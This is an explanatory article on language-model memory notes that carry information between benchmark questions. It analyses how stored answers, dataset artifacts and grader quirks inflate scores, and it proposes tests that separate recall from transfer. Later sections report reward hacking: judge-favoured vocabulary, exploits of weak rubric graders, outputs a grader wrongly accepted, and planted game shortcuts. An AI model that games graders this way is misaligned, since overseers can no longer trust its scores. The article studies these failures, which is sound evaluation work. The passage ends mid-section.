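# Memory notes that store benchmark answers instead of transferable strategies

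## How a model carries notes from one test question to the next

A large language model is a program that takes in a text, the prompt, and produces a text in reply. Training sets its weights, the numbers that determine how it replies, and ordinary use doesn't change them. A model that has just worked through a long mathematics problem therefore retains nothing from it when it starts the next one. Benchmarks, the standard tests of such models, are sets of questions with known answers. The model usually answers each question separately, a grader (a program or another model) marks the answer right or wrong, and the score is the share of answers marked right.

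In test-time learning, the system instead keeps information from earlier questions and uses it on later ones, so it can improve during the test. Some methods do this by adjusting the weights, which is expensive and, for outside users of many commercial models, impossible. Other methods leave the weights unchanged and store the information as text. The system writes notes after some questions, and these notes serve as its memory, which it reads as part of the prompt for later questions.

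*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the conditions of such a test. Questions arrive one at a time in a task stream, and the system must finish each one before it sees the next. Nobody supplies the correct answers along the way, so the system can learn only from its past work and its own checks on that work.

When a model carries notes from one test question to the next, its score may rise because it has found a method that works on any question of that kind. Its notes may instead contain the answer to a question that later returns in different words, or a fact about how the grader marks. To tell these cases apart, one has to know what the notes contain and how that content got there.

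### The generator and the curator

*Dynamic Cheatsheet* (Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known system of this sort. The system uses a language model as a generator, which answers the question, and as a curator, which rewrites the notes. In the experiments, a single model filled both roles under different prompts, though the design also allows two separate models.

Let x₁, x₂, …, xₙ be the questions in order of arrival, and let Mᵢ be the notes that the generator reads with question xᵢ. The simpler variant, DC-Cu (short for "cumulative"), repeats two steps:

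```
yᵢ   = Gen(xᵢ, Mᵢ)
Mᵢ₊₁ = Cur(Mᵢ, xᵢ, yᵢ)
```

The generator takes the question and the current notes and produces an answer, yᵢ. The curator then takes the old notes, the question and that answer, and writes the notes for the next question. At x₁ the notes are empty, so the generator has only the question. At x₂ it also has the notes the curator wrote after x₁. By x₅₀ the notes may contain information from forty-nine earlier questions, but they contain nothing from x₅₀ itself, because in DC-Cu the curator receives a question only after the generator has answered it.

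The formula for Cur doesn't limit what the curator writes. The curator receives the full question and answer, and could copy both into the notes word for word. Suzgun and colleagues discourage this only in the curator's prompt, where they ask for strategies that generalise.

The curator also rewrites the complete notes every time, so anything it fails to copy is lost. Suzgun and colleagues saw cases in which the model wrote a placeholder stating that earlier content was preserved, instead of copying the content. In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) report a more drastic case from running Dynamic Cheatsheet on AppWorld, a benchmark in which a model writes code to operate simulated applications such as email. At step 60 the notes were 18,282 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one) and accuracy was 66.7%. One step later the curator had cut the notes to 122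 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% that the model reached without notes. This is a single case study by researchers with a rival design to promote, but the risk follows directly from the loop, because one bad rewrite can erase everything the system has learned.

### Fetching similar questions before answering

DC-Cu has two weaknesses that its designers point out. The curator cannot adapt the notes to a question before the generator answers it, and past questions and answers are lost unless the curator chose to write them down. A second variant, DC-RS ("retrieval and synthesis"), deals with both by adding a retriever and reversing the order of work:

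```
Rᵢ = Retr(xᵢ, {(xⱼ, yⱼ) : j < i}, k)
Mᵢ = Cur(Mᵢ₋₁, xᵢ, Rᵢ)
yᵢ = Gen(xᵢ, Mᵢ)
```

When question xᵢ arrives, the retriever searches an archive of all earlier questions, each stored with the model's output. A separate program converts every question into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for questions with similar content. The retriever compares these lists and returns the k closest questions with their outputs. Suzgun and colleagues set k to 3 after finding no significant gain from 5 or 7. The curator reads the three pairs, the old notes and the new question, then rewrites the notes before the generator answers.

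In DC-Cu, the curator sees every answer once, right after the generator produces it. In DC-RS, each answer goes into an archive, and the curator sees it only if a later question resembles the one it belongs to. The resemblance may be loose, as with two geometry problems that can be solved with the same theorem, or the questions may be near-duplicates, which differ in wording or detail but have the same answer or almost the same solution. Similarity search is well suited to finding near-duplicates, so when one comes up, the earlier output is likely to be among the three that the curator reads.

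The curator in DC-RS also reads the new question before the generator answers it. The curator's prompt, printed in full in the conference version of *Dynamic Cheatsheet* (Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2026), ends with the new question and a request that the notes help the model with it. The curator could therefore start solving the question in the notes. The generator would then benefit from a second pass over the problem as well as from memory, and the score would combine the two benefits.

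The same prompt sets the format of the notes. Each entry has a description, which includes the question numbers it draws on, and an example, which may be a piece of code, a worked solution or a strategy. A counter records how often the entry has helped to solve a problem. The notes may total about 2,000 to 2,500 words, which is ample room for either general advice or a few dozen short answers.

### A curator with no answer key

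Neither variant gives the curator the correct answers, so it must judge whether the generator was right. The outputs that the retriever fetches are also the model's own, and they are not marked as right or wrong. Any answer in the notes is therefore one that the model once gave and the curator judged plausible, and it may be wrong.

How much this matters depends on how easily the curator can check the work. It can quickly verify that an arithmetic expression equals 24, but it has no comparable test for a multiple-choice answer in graduate-level chemistry, so if it shares the generator's misconception, it will approve the mistake. Zhang and colleagues ran DC-Cu with and without access to correct answers on two financial analysis benchmarks. FiNER requires labeling items in financial documents with one of 139 types, and Formula requires calculations with financial concepts. The bare model,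 DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 70.7% on FiNER and 67.5% on Formula. DC-Cu scored 74.2% and 69.5% when the note-writing step had access to correct answers, but 68.3% and 62.5% when it did not, which was worse than using no notes.

On AppWorld the same system, again without correct answers, raised the average score from 42.4% to 51.9%. Feedback probably explains the difference. Code on AppWorld either runs or fails, which gives the curator some evidence of whether the attempt was sound, whereas a wrong label in a financial document produces no error message. Suzgun and colleagues describe the resulting danger that a faulty heuristic can spread through the notes to a whole cluster of related questions, just as a good one does.

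### What other systems store

Other designs differ from Dynamic Cheatsheet mainly in what they store. Reflexion (Shinn et al., 2023) stores the model's written reflections on its own failed attempts, usually the last one to three, and supplies them when the model tries the same task again. ReasoningBank stores strategies, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a longer explanation. The model judges for itself which attempts succeeded, then draws strategies from both successes and failures. Agentic Context Engineering (ACE) stores a "playbook" of bullet points, each with counts of how often it helped or harmed. It adds or edits individual points, whereas Dynamic Cheatsheet rewrites its whole memory.

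Researchers disagree about how to classify Dynamic Cheatsheet. Ouyang and colleagues place it among methods that store "instance-level concepts", meaning material tied to particular problems, and contrast it with their own high-level strategies. In *ArcMemo*, Ho, Si and colleagues (2025) credit it with beginning to overcome that limitation, because it keeps an evolving summary of experience. They object mainly that the summary is a single block that the generator has to read in full. Both descriptions can be true of the same program. The loop determines when the notes change and who changes them, but whether a given note is tied to one problem depends on what the curator writes.

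### Three notes about the Game of 24

The Game of 24 is an arithmetic puzzle. The player gets four numbers and must combine them, using each exactly once with addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and parentheses, to make 24. It was the showpiece of the Dynamic Cheatsheet experiments, in which the model GPT-4o went from solving 10% of the puzzles to solving 99%. Suppose that a system has just solved the puzzle 7 7 8 11. It might write any of the following in its notes:

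- "7 7 8 11 gives 8 × (7 + 7 − 11)."
- "Look for a factor pair such as 3 and 8."
- A short Python program that tries every combination of the four numbers and prints one that equals 24.

The line about 7 7 8 11 is a stored answer, which means a note that helps only with one question or its near-duplicates. The advice about factor pairs is a heuristic, because it suggests a promising place to search but doesn't guarantee a solution. The program is a transferable procedure, which means a note that helps with tasks of the same kind whose answers differ from any seen before. It can simply try every expression, since four numbers have at most 24 orderings, 64 choices of operations and five ways to place the parentheses. A computer can run through the resulting 7,680 expressions, at most, almost instantly.

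If the same puzzle comes up again, the generator can copy the stored answer and be right. The heuristic can also lead to a solution, because 8 is among the numbers and the other three make 3 (7 + 7 − 11). The program finds the solution as it did before. Since all three notes can produce a correct answer, repeating the puzzle gives almost no information about which one the system holds.

The notes differ in how well they handle a new puzzle, such as 3 3 8 8. The stored answer doesn't help. The heuristic is misleading, because 3 × 8 makes 24 but no operation turns the remaining 3 and 8 into the 0 or 1 that would leave 24 unchanged. The solution is 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3), which involves fractions. The program finds it only if its author allowed for rounding, because ordinary computer arithmetic gives a result very slightly below 24, and a program that requires exact equality will reject it. A bug in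 a stored program recurs on every puzzle that triggers it.

The puzzle 6 8 8 12 can be solved with 6 × (8 + 8 − 12), which has the same form as the stored answer 8 × (7 + 7 − 11). A generator given the stored answer might copy that form. The heuristic also helps if the generator treats "such as" as allowing other pairs and tries 4 and 6 instead of 3 and 8. A stored answer can therefore help somewhat with a puzzle that has different numbers, but only when the solutions are almost the same, which makes the two puzzles near-duplicates.

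A different arithmetic game to consider is Math Equation Balancer, from Suzgun and colleagues' own experiments. It presents an equation with the operators missing, e.g. 1 ? 2 ? 3 = 6, and asks for operators that make it true. The stored answer is useless here, and a hint about the factors of 24 is nearly useless. The program also fails if it is run unchanged, because it takes four numbers instead of three, shuffles numbers that must stay in order, and searches for a result of 24 instead of 6. Only the idea of having a computer try every combination carries over. A capable model could rewrite the program around that idea in a minute or so, and might well have thought of it without the notes.

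| Note | 7 7 8 11 again | A new Game of 24 puzzle | Equation balancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored answer | Full value | None, unless the solution has the same shape | None |
| Factor-pair heuristic | Useful | Useful on some puzzles, misleading on others | Next to none |
| Brute-force program | Full value | Full value, if free of bugs | None as written; the idea behind it may help |

The entries in the last column are inferences about the notes. For example, Suzgun and colleagues did not try a Game of 24 solver on equation balancing, a task for which the models found and stored their own routine.

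Real notes are more mixed than these three. Suzgun and colleagues reproduce part of GPT-4o's notes after 100 puzzles under DC-RS, and the excerpt consists of one entry with a use count of 99. The entry describes the game, recommends testing combinations systematically, gives the worked solution to 6 8 8 12, offers some tips about parentheses and division, and includes a heading for Python code. Because it combines a stored answer, several heuristics and a procedure, counting entries or reading their titles isn't enough to tell which of these helped the model.

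Notes can also raise scores by recording grader quirks or dataset artifacts, which are neither answers nor methods. A grader quirk is a way in which the grader's verdict departs from what the task asks for. For example, a grader for the Game of 24 might check that an expression equals 24 but not which numbers it uses. The note "always answer 12 + 12" would then earn full marks on every puzzle, including ones the system had never seen, without solving any. A dataset artifact is a regularity in one benchmark's questions or answers that is not part of the skill being tested. If no puzzle in a collection needed a fraction, the note "never try fractions" would speed up the search without ruling out every solution to any puzzle in that collection. Elsewhere, it would prevent the system from solving 3 3 8 8, which does need a fraction. Both examples are invented, but they show why success on new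 questions is weak evidence of skill when those questions come from the same benchmark and go to the same grader.

### Transfer as a matter of distance

The example suggests that notes transfer to different degrees. The stored answer helps with the same puzzle and a few closely related ones. The brute-force program helps with every puzzle in the family but is much less useful outside it.

A note helps with more puzzles if it is written more generally. A program for the Game of 24 that takes the target as an input, instead of having 24 built in, also solves puzzles with a target of 36. If it accepts any quantity of numbers, it covers still more games. Ho and colleagues apply this principle to the format of their notes. They work on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of coloured-grid puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from examples. In early versions, they found that automatic summaries of solutions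 were occasionally too specific. One summary combined counting, drawing columns and sorting in a single note, which is of little use for a puzzle that needs only the sorting. Their alternative stores each operation separately and leaves the details open, so that a note on sorting objects takes the sorting criterion as an input. With notes of this type, the score on ARC-AGI-1 rose from 55.17 to 59.33. This is a modest gain, on a benchmark whose puzzles differ from each other far more than two rounds of the Game of 24 do.

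*RIZZ* (2026), which builds on ACE, observes that a rule that helps with one family of tasks may be harmful for another. It therefore keeps separate playbooks for narrow groups of tasks, for families and for the whole system, and requires evidence from several groups before adding a rule to the general playbook. The factor-pair heuristic shows that such caution is needed even within a single game, since it misleads on 3 3 8 8.

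How far a test requires notes to transfer depends on how much its questions differ. Suzgun and colleagues assume in their formal description that all questions in a stream come from the same distribution, and they report that their method does best when the questions share a structure. The Game of 24 is an extreme case because its 100 test puzzles are all instances of one problem. Zhang and colleagues remark that a game of this kind may need only "a single reusable rule". Once GPT-4o had a working solver in its notes, the solver could handle every remaining puzzle. The solver is a real procedure and transfers fully to puzzles of the same kind, but a high score on them does not measure how useful it is for other tasks. The equation game suggests that it is of very little use for them unless it is rewritten.

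## How a stored answer raises a later score

A stored answer, such as "7 7 8 11 gives 8 × (7 + 7 − 11)", can raise a later score only if the same question or a near-duplicate comes up again. The system must then find the note among its other notes. The stored answer must also be better than what the model would produce without it, because the note can't raise the score of a model that already solves the puzzle every time.

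For a question that returns, let b be the chance that the model answers correctly without the note, s the chance that the stored answer is correct, and f the chance that the system finds the note and the model follows it. With the note, the chance of a correct answer is f·s + (1 − f)·b. Subtracting b leaves the gain:

```
gain on a returning question = f × (s − b)
```

The gain is negative when the note is wrong more often than a fresh attempt would be.

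For an exact repeat, f is usually high. The generator in DC-Cu reads all the notes, and a similarity search will rank an identical question at or near the top. Models also tend to follow the notes they read. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied three systems that retrieve earlier tasks as examples, one for querying health records, one for planning a car's path and one for identifying network attacks. The more closely a new task resembled a retrieved one, the more closely the model's output resembled the stored output. Xiong and colleagues call this the experience-following property, and it held for mistakes as well as for correct work. The gain from a repeated question therefore depends mostly on s − b, which is how much more reliable the note is than the model.

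### How a question comes back

The simplest way to repeat questions is to run the same test several times and keep the notes between runs. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *MemRL* with the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a very difficult benchmark covering many academic disciplines. Gemini-3-pro scored 35.7% without memory and 57.0% with memory on the tenth pass.

After each attempt, the MemRL system receives feedback on whether the answer was right. If it was, the system stores the question, the model's solution and a short summary of the approach. If it was wrong, the system stores the failed solution with a reflection on what went wrong. On later attempts, it puts the retrieved notes into the prompt, with successful and failed ones under separate headings. When an HLE question is repeated, the prompt can therefore include the model's earlier solution and show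 that the grader accepted it.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues call the HLE gain "Runtime Memorization" and distinguish it from the transfer they see on other benchmarks. HLE questions have little in common, so a note about one rarely helps with another. One of their experiments supports this reading, since notes from other questions added nothing measurable. The system solved 61.0% of the questions at least once in the ten passes when it was restricted to feedback from the same question, and 60.6% when it had access to notes from all questions.

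The system also gives every note a utility score meant to favour useful notes in later searches. The score starts at 0 and moves 30% of the way towards the reward each time the model uses the note. If a success earns a reward of 1, and a note produces the right answer to the same question on three passes, its score rises to 0.30, 0.51 and then 0.66. A stored answer can earn a high score as easily as a method can, so a high score doesn't show that a note transfers to other questions.

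Questions also return when a system retries the ones it has failed, as Reflexion does. Retries can raise the score even if the notes are worthless, since a model with a 40% chance of solving each task will solve some of its failed tasks on the next try. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that notes about failures helped agents solve some of the tasks they had failed but rarely brought lasting gains on new ones.

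Even in a single pass through a dataset, a stored answer can raise a later score if the dataset contains duplicates. Xiong and colleagues had to filter duplicates out of a set of questions about health records before using it, which left 2,392 tasks. Near-duplicates are harder to spot than exact copies. Zhang, Wang and colleagues present a pair of tasks from an operating-system benchmark as an example of a transferable lesson. The earlier task requires eleven changes to the settings of a remote-login service, including port 2222, no root login, at most two sessions and a 300-second interval. The later task requires those four settings, with the same values, and a backup file. The model could solve most of it by copying commands from the earlier one. In three of the six examples in the same collection, the later task repeats the earlier one word for word.

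Finally, a system may write its notes on the very questions that later determine its score. The scored run can then look quite strict, with frozen memory and one attempt per question, although the notes already contain solutions to the test. Zhang, Wang and colleagues took the notes that Gemini-3-pro had accumulated over ten passes through HLE and gave them to three other models:

| Model reading the notes | Without notes | With notes |
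|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 15.0% | 53.1% |
| Gemini-3-flash | 34.7% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5.2 (High) | 35.4% | 57.1% |

Stored answers would explain the scores at least as well as their conclusion that the notes capture problem-solving patterns that work for any model. The experiments held out no HLE questions, so the three models apparently answered the same questions Gemini-3-pro had worked on when it wrote the notes. The models' scores spanned 20 points without notes, but with notes they were within about five points of each other and close to Gemini-3-pro's own 57.0%. One would expect this if the models were mostly copying solutions, because their scores would then depend much more on the contents of the notes than on each model's ability. General methods should have left strong and weak models with different scores, and notes about other questions had already been shown to give the system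 almost no benefit on HLE.

### What right-or-wrong feedback adds

Suppose a model answers a question, gets no feedback and writes its answer down. When the question returns, the stored answer is right exactly as often as a first attempt, because it is one, so s equals b. Copying the note makes the second answer match the first, but the gain is zero however faithfully the model copies it.

The model can still gain if it can check its own work, as with an expression that must equal 24, but on many questions it can't check its answer. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked GPT-3.5 to review its answers and try again, up to twice. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model kept its initial answer 74.7% of the time, and when it changed an answer, it more often made a correct one wrong than a wrong one correct. On CommonSenseQA,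 a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, accuracy fell from 75.8% to 41.8%. Part of that fall may come from the prompt, which told the model to find problems with its answer. Rereading an old note puts less pressure on a system to change its answer.

Huang and colleagues also ran a version in which they used the correct labels to determine when the model should stop retrying. The model kept every answer that was already right and retried only the wrong ones. Accuracy on CommonSenseQA rose from 75.8% to 89.7%.

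Even blind guessing improves on multiple-choice questions when the system learns which guesses were wrong, so a rising score can look like an ability to learn from mistakes. For example, a system that knows nothing about the subject might take a test with four options per question. After each pass, it learns only whether each answer was right or wrong, and it records the result. On later passes, it repeats right answers and never tries a wrong option twice.

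- On the first pass it guesses among four options, and 1/4 of its answers are right.
- On the second pass it keeps that quarter. On the other 3/4 of the questions three options remain, so it gets another 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/4 right, for a total of 50%.
- On the third pass half of the questions are still open, with two options each. It gets 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 more, for a total of 75%.
- On the fourth pass the remaining quarter of the questions have only one option left, and the score reaches 100%.

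With m options, the score after k passes is k/m, because the correct option is equally likely to come at any place in the order in which the system tries them. A system that starts with some knowledge does better. If it gets a share p right on the first pass and then guesses among the remaining options, its score on pass k is

```
p + (1 − p) × (k − 1)/(m − 1)
```

The following table gives the score on each pass for a four-option test.

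| System | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Pass 3 | Pass 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing, no feedback | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Guessing, told right or wrong | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| 40% known at the start, told right or wrong | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| Guessing, shown the correct answer | 25% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

CommonSenseQA has five options, and the model had up to two retries. Putting p = 75.8%, m = 5 and k = 3 into the formula gives 87.9% for a system that retries by picking at random from the options it hasn't yet tried. GPT-3.5, which reasoned about what it had got wrong, scored less than two points higher.

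Elimination works only when there are few possible answers. The answers to AIME, a mathematics competition that Suzgun and colleagues used, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so four passes of blind guessing would solve only 0.4% of the problems. Feedback still helps on AIME because a model's attempts vary. The model sometimes solves a problem that it usually fails, and the system can keep that solution once the grader marks it correct.

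Repeated attempts account for much of the HLE result. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues gave Gemini-3-pro ten independent attempts at each question without memory, it answered 52.4% of the questions correctly at least once. With memory, the figure was 60.6%. Repetition alone therefore accounts for 16.7 of the 24.9 points gained over the starting score of 35.7%. The memory probably helped mainly by preserving successful attempts, which the system could identify only from the grader's verdicts. On the last pass, the system answered 57.0% of the questions correctly, nearly as many as it had ever solved.

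Comparing two ways of choosing among repeated attempts gives an estimate of how much the verdict helps. *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (2026) reports 32 attempts at each of 500 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. The natural choice without labels is the most frequent answer, whereas labels make it possible to pick a correct answer whenever any attempt contains it. Using labels raised the score by 22.4 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 10.8 points for Qwen3-4B. These gains are upper limits on the benefit, and they include luck, because 32 blind guesses at a four-option question will almost certainly include the right answer.

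Feedback also matters when questions are merely similar. Xiong and colleagues removed duplicates from their health-record questions before comparing rules for what to store. Their system answered 13.0% of the questions correctly when it stored every output, and 38.9% when it stored only outputs that matched the correct answers. The same change raised the driving system's score from 32.5% to 50.9%. In both cases, storing everything scored lower than using a small fixed set of correct examples and adding nothing. The gains can't come from exact repeats, so they come from the answer key, which kept mistakes out of the notes before the model could copy them.

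### Recall and transfer in one score

A benchmark score usually combines questions for which the notes hold an answer with questions for which they don't. Let r be the share of questions that the stored answers cover, and a_r the accuracy on those questions. Let a₀ be the model's accuracy without notes, and t the true transfer gain, meaning the number of points that the notes add on questions whose answers they don't contain. The score is the weighted average of the two groups:

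```
score = r·a_r + (1 − r)·(a₀ + t)
```

Suppose that a model scores 40% without notes, the notes hold answers to 15% of the questions, and the model gets 95% of those right. Suppose also that the notes are useless for everything else, so t = 0. Then the score is

```
0.15 × 95% + 0.85 × 40% = 14.25% + 34% = 48.25%
```

The system has gained 8.25 points without becoming any better at a question it hasn't seen. A researcher who sees only the two totals, 40% and 48.25%, can't tell this system from one that has learned a useful method. With a_r fixed at 95%, all of the following combinations produce the same score:

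| Share covered by stored answers (r) | Transfer gain (t) |
|---|---|
| 0% | +8.25 points |
| 5% | +5.8 points |
| 10% | +3.1 points |
| 15% | 0 |
| 20% | −3.4 points |

In the last row the notes make the model worse on new questions, and the stored answers hide the damage.

The formula assumes that the model would do equally well on both groups without notes. If the repeated questions are easier, the baseline for the others is below a₀, and each group needs its own baseline measurement.

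The value of r depends on how questions repeat. In a single pass over 100 questions that contain 15 pairs of duplicates, r is at most 15%, not 30%, because the system has no note about the first question in each pair when it answers it. In a second pass over the same questions, r can be 100%. When it is, the formula reduces to score = a_r, which does not include t, so even a high score gives no information about transfer.

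For such a system, one has to measure t on other questions. Zhang, Wang and colleagues did this for every benchmark except HLE. On BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, the score rose from 48.5% to 59.5% over ten passes through the same tasks, but the finished notes raised the score on held-out tasks from 48.5% to only 50.8%. On a set of database tasks, the gain was about ten points on both the repeated and the held-out tasks. The database notes evidently contained something useful for new tasks, while most of the programming gain was limited to the tasks used to write the notes.

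### The coverage bound

Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026), in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, derive a closely related formula. They argue that a system that only writes and retrieves notes shouldn't count as having learned in the way that a system with updated weights has. Their theorem concerns tasks that combine two known things, for example a drug and a medical condition, whose interaction the system has to predict. With k things there are N = k(k − 1)/2 pairs. If the notes hold the correct results for n of these pairs, and α is the model's accuracy on the others, then

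```
accuracy ≤ n/N + (1 − n/N)·α
```

This is the mixture formula with r = n/N, perfect accuracy on the covered pairs, and α in place of a₀ + t. It is an upper limit because it assumes that every stored result is correct and that the system always finds it. Notes written without an answer key will often not meet these conditions.

Xu and colleagues derive a claim about the limits of notes from this formula by assuming that the model can't fully work out the rule of combination from the examples in its prompt, so α stays below some ceiling under 100%, however many examples the prompt contains. Reaching an accuracy above that ceiling then requires storing more pairs. For 20 things there are 190 pairs. If α can't exceed 40% and the target is 90%, the notes must cover at least (0.9 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4) = 5/6 of the pairs, or 159 stored results. The number of results required grows roughly with the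 square of the number of things. A system that learns the rule in its weights may need far fewer examples, provided that the rule is simple and the training method suits it.

The assumption certainly holds when there is no rule to find. If the results for different pairs are unrelated, stored results don't help predict the rest, and with four equally likely outcomes no system can beat 25% on those. A benchmark of disconnected facts is close to this case, so stored answers can raise its score only by covering more questions.

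The bound no longer applies once the model reaches the target accuracy on new pairs with the help of its notes. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this and say it can happen through better retrieval, more examples, or a rule that the model infers or reads in the prompt. In their illustration, one combines two numbers by multiplying them, adding a secret constant and taking the remainder after division by a prime, say 101. Anyone who knows the form of the rule can work out the constant from a single example. If 5 and 9 give 52, the constant is 52 − 45 = 7, so 20 and 30 give 1. Xu and colleagues expect language models to do badly at such arithmetic when the prime is large, but a model that can run code should have no trouble with it. The Game of 24 is similar, because a working program makes stored answers unnecessary.

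The theorem therefore shows how much coverage a system needs if notes don't transfer, but it doesn't show that notes in general fail to transfer. One has to measure transfer for each task. Xu and colleagues report no experiment of their own comparing notes with updated weights in a current model.

They propose a test in which a system would work in one field for many sessions, meeting each concept only in isolation, and then face questions that combine the concepts in ways it has never seen. Researchers would measure its accuracy with its memory intact and again with the relevant acquired note withheld, whether that note records a past case or states a rule. They would also compare systems that retrieve past cases, retrieve summarised rules, update their weights, or combine retrieval with weight updates, giving each the same number of examples and the same computing budget.

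Withholding the notes shows whether an ability resides in the model or in the text. Dynamic Cheatsheet never changes the model's weights, so removing all the notes returns the model to its baseline, whether they held 100 answers or one excellent program. Xu and colleagues accept that a rule or a program can generalise perfectly while it sits in the prompt, so their distinction between notes and weights is separate from the distinction between stored answers and transferable procedures.

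A narrower version of the test would separate those two. Before each question, it would withhold only the notes that came from that question or its near-duplicates. In the mixture formula, this sets r to zero and leaves a score of a₀ + t. Stored answers would no longer help, but the system could still use a program it wrote while solving other puzzles.

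## Notes about the grader and the dataset

A note with general advice, such as "when unsure, choose C", can help with questions the system has never seen, even though it contains nothing about their subject. Withholding the notes that came from a question doesn't remove this kind of advice, so in the mixture formula it raises t, the term meant to measure transfer. Whether that is a fault depends on whether the note describes the answer format, the dataset or the grader.

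### Format, dataset and grader

Format knowledge is knowledge of the form an answer must take. For example, contestants know that AIME answers are whole numbers up to 999. A system with this rule in its notes won't answer with a fraction, and it can recheck its work if it gets 1,204. The rule doesn't help a system learn mathematics, but storing it is legitimate because it is part of the task. It distorts a comparison only if one system has it and another doesn't, and researchers can fix that by putting the rule in both prompts.

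Notes can change results just by fixing the format of an agent's output. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined cases in which notes had turned an agent's safe response into an unsafe one. In some of these cases, the agent had seemed safe because its output was too malformed to carry out the task, and the notes had mainly repaired the format. Such repairs accounted for 18% to 39% of the cases on a benchmark of simulated household tasks, depending on the model, and 0% to 17% on a web-browsing benchmark.

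A dataset artifact is specific to one set of questions. Suppose C is the correct answer to 40% of the questions in a four-option benchmark, and a model has to guess on 30% of them. Random guessing gets 25% of those right, while always choosing C gets 40% right, so the note "when unsure, choose C" adds 0.30 × (40% − 25%) = 4.5 points. On another benchmark, where C is correct 20% of the time, the same note lowers the score by 1.5 points.

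The artifact can also be a common verdict. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a language model that rated code from 1 to 5 while an optimizer rewrote its instructions to bring its ratings closer to reference ratings. One rewrite removed the rating criteria. The model stopped producing usable ratings, the scoring program silently entered a 3 in place of each one, and the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points because 3 was, on average, closer to the reference ratings than the model's real ratings had been. A note such as "rate everything 3" would have achieved the same improvement, but it would fail on a collection of mostly excellent or mostly terrible code.

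A grader quirk is a peculiarity of whatever marks the answers. In another of Wahi's cases, an agent reviewed documents and explained the defects it found, and a language model judged the explanations. By rewriting the prompt, the optimizer filled the explanations with vocabulary the judge favoured. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, although the agent had become no better at finding defects. Wahi's system kept no notes, but notes also reach the model through the prompt, so a line in them could have the same effect.

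Such a note can arise without any intention to cheat. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) distinguishes deliberate exploitation of a grader from cases in which a weak grader passes bad work. A curator that sees only the verdict can't tell the two apart, so it may record the method behind an undeserved pass as successful, and later runs will then repeat it.

Dynamic Cheatsheet's curator can't do this, because it receives no verdicts. But a system that judges its own attempts has an internal grader, which can have quirks too. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) examined the notes that ReasoningBank wrote on simulated shopping tasks. Of the notes labeled as successes, 52.9% with a Gemini model and 59.5% with a GPT model came from attempts that the benchmark scored as failures. Most of these notes therefore recorded what the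 internal judge would accept despite the benchmark rejecting it.

Format knowledge and grader quirks can be hard to tell apart. One of Wahi's graders compared the passage an agent quoted with a reference passage, and required at least half of the words that appeared in either passage to appear in both. If the reference has 50 words and the agent quotes only the 20 that matter, the overlap is 40% and a correct answer fails. The note "quote the whole clause" prevents this failure. It records format knowledge if the task asks for whole clauses, but a grader quirk if the task only asks the agent to identify the violation.

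### Why new questions don't expose these notes

If C was common among a benchmark's old answers, it will probably be common among the new ones, and the same grader will still favour the same words. To expose notes of this kind, one has to change the thing they describe:

| Note | New questions, same benchmark | New dataset, same grader | Same dataset, new grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999" | Helps | Helps if the answers have this form | Helps |
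| "When unsure, choose C" | Helps | Useless or harmful, unless C is common there too | Helps |
| "Use the grader's favourite terms" | Helps | Helps | Useless, unless the new grader shares the preference |

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studied training a model's weights, shows that a model can keep exploiting a grader's quirks on new questions. A language model graded answers to medical and science questions during training. The researchers then scored a separate set of evaluation questions with both the training grader and a panel of reference graders. When the training grader was the fairly weak GPT-4o-mini, its scores rose sharply, while the panel's rose much less and levelled off. In the medical runs, the panel rejected about 39% of the newly credited items early in training, and about 25 percentage points more by the end. With a stronger training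 grader, the two sets of scores stayed close together. A researcher who looked only at the weak grader's scores on new questions would have seen what appeared to be a large, general improvement.

Repairing a grader can make a note about its quirks useless. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for agents, reports that an agent trained with the benchmark's first grader learned to produce outputs that the grader wrongly accepted. Adding a general check on style stopped the exploit, and would have made a note describing it useless too.

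Changing the grader doesn't expose every quirk. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, warns that some exploits still work after a change of task, format or grader. Two language models used as judges may well both favor polished prose, in which case a note that recommends it will raise scores from both.

Testing on a different benchmark is a check for dataset artifacts. *Harmony Harness* (2026) describes an automatic search that rewrites the program around a coding model. One search reached a perfect score on 30 security tasks, where the original program had scored 46.7, but the researchers found that the score was an artifact. They base their claims instead on tasks hidden from the search and on a second benchmark, where a program tailored to one benchmark's typical crashes could not do well.

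### A shortcut that works on every new word

A model can carry knowledge of a way around the task from one question to the next, as happened in an experiment by Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026). In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, they planted shortcuts in text games so that a program could reliably detect when a model used one. Their memory experiment used Wordle, in which the player guesses a secret five-letter word using feedback on earlier guesses, and the shortcut revealed the word. Each run consisted of ten games in a row, and the model kept everything from the earlier games in its prompt, with no curator to summarise it.

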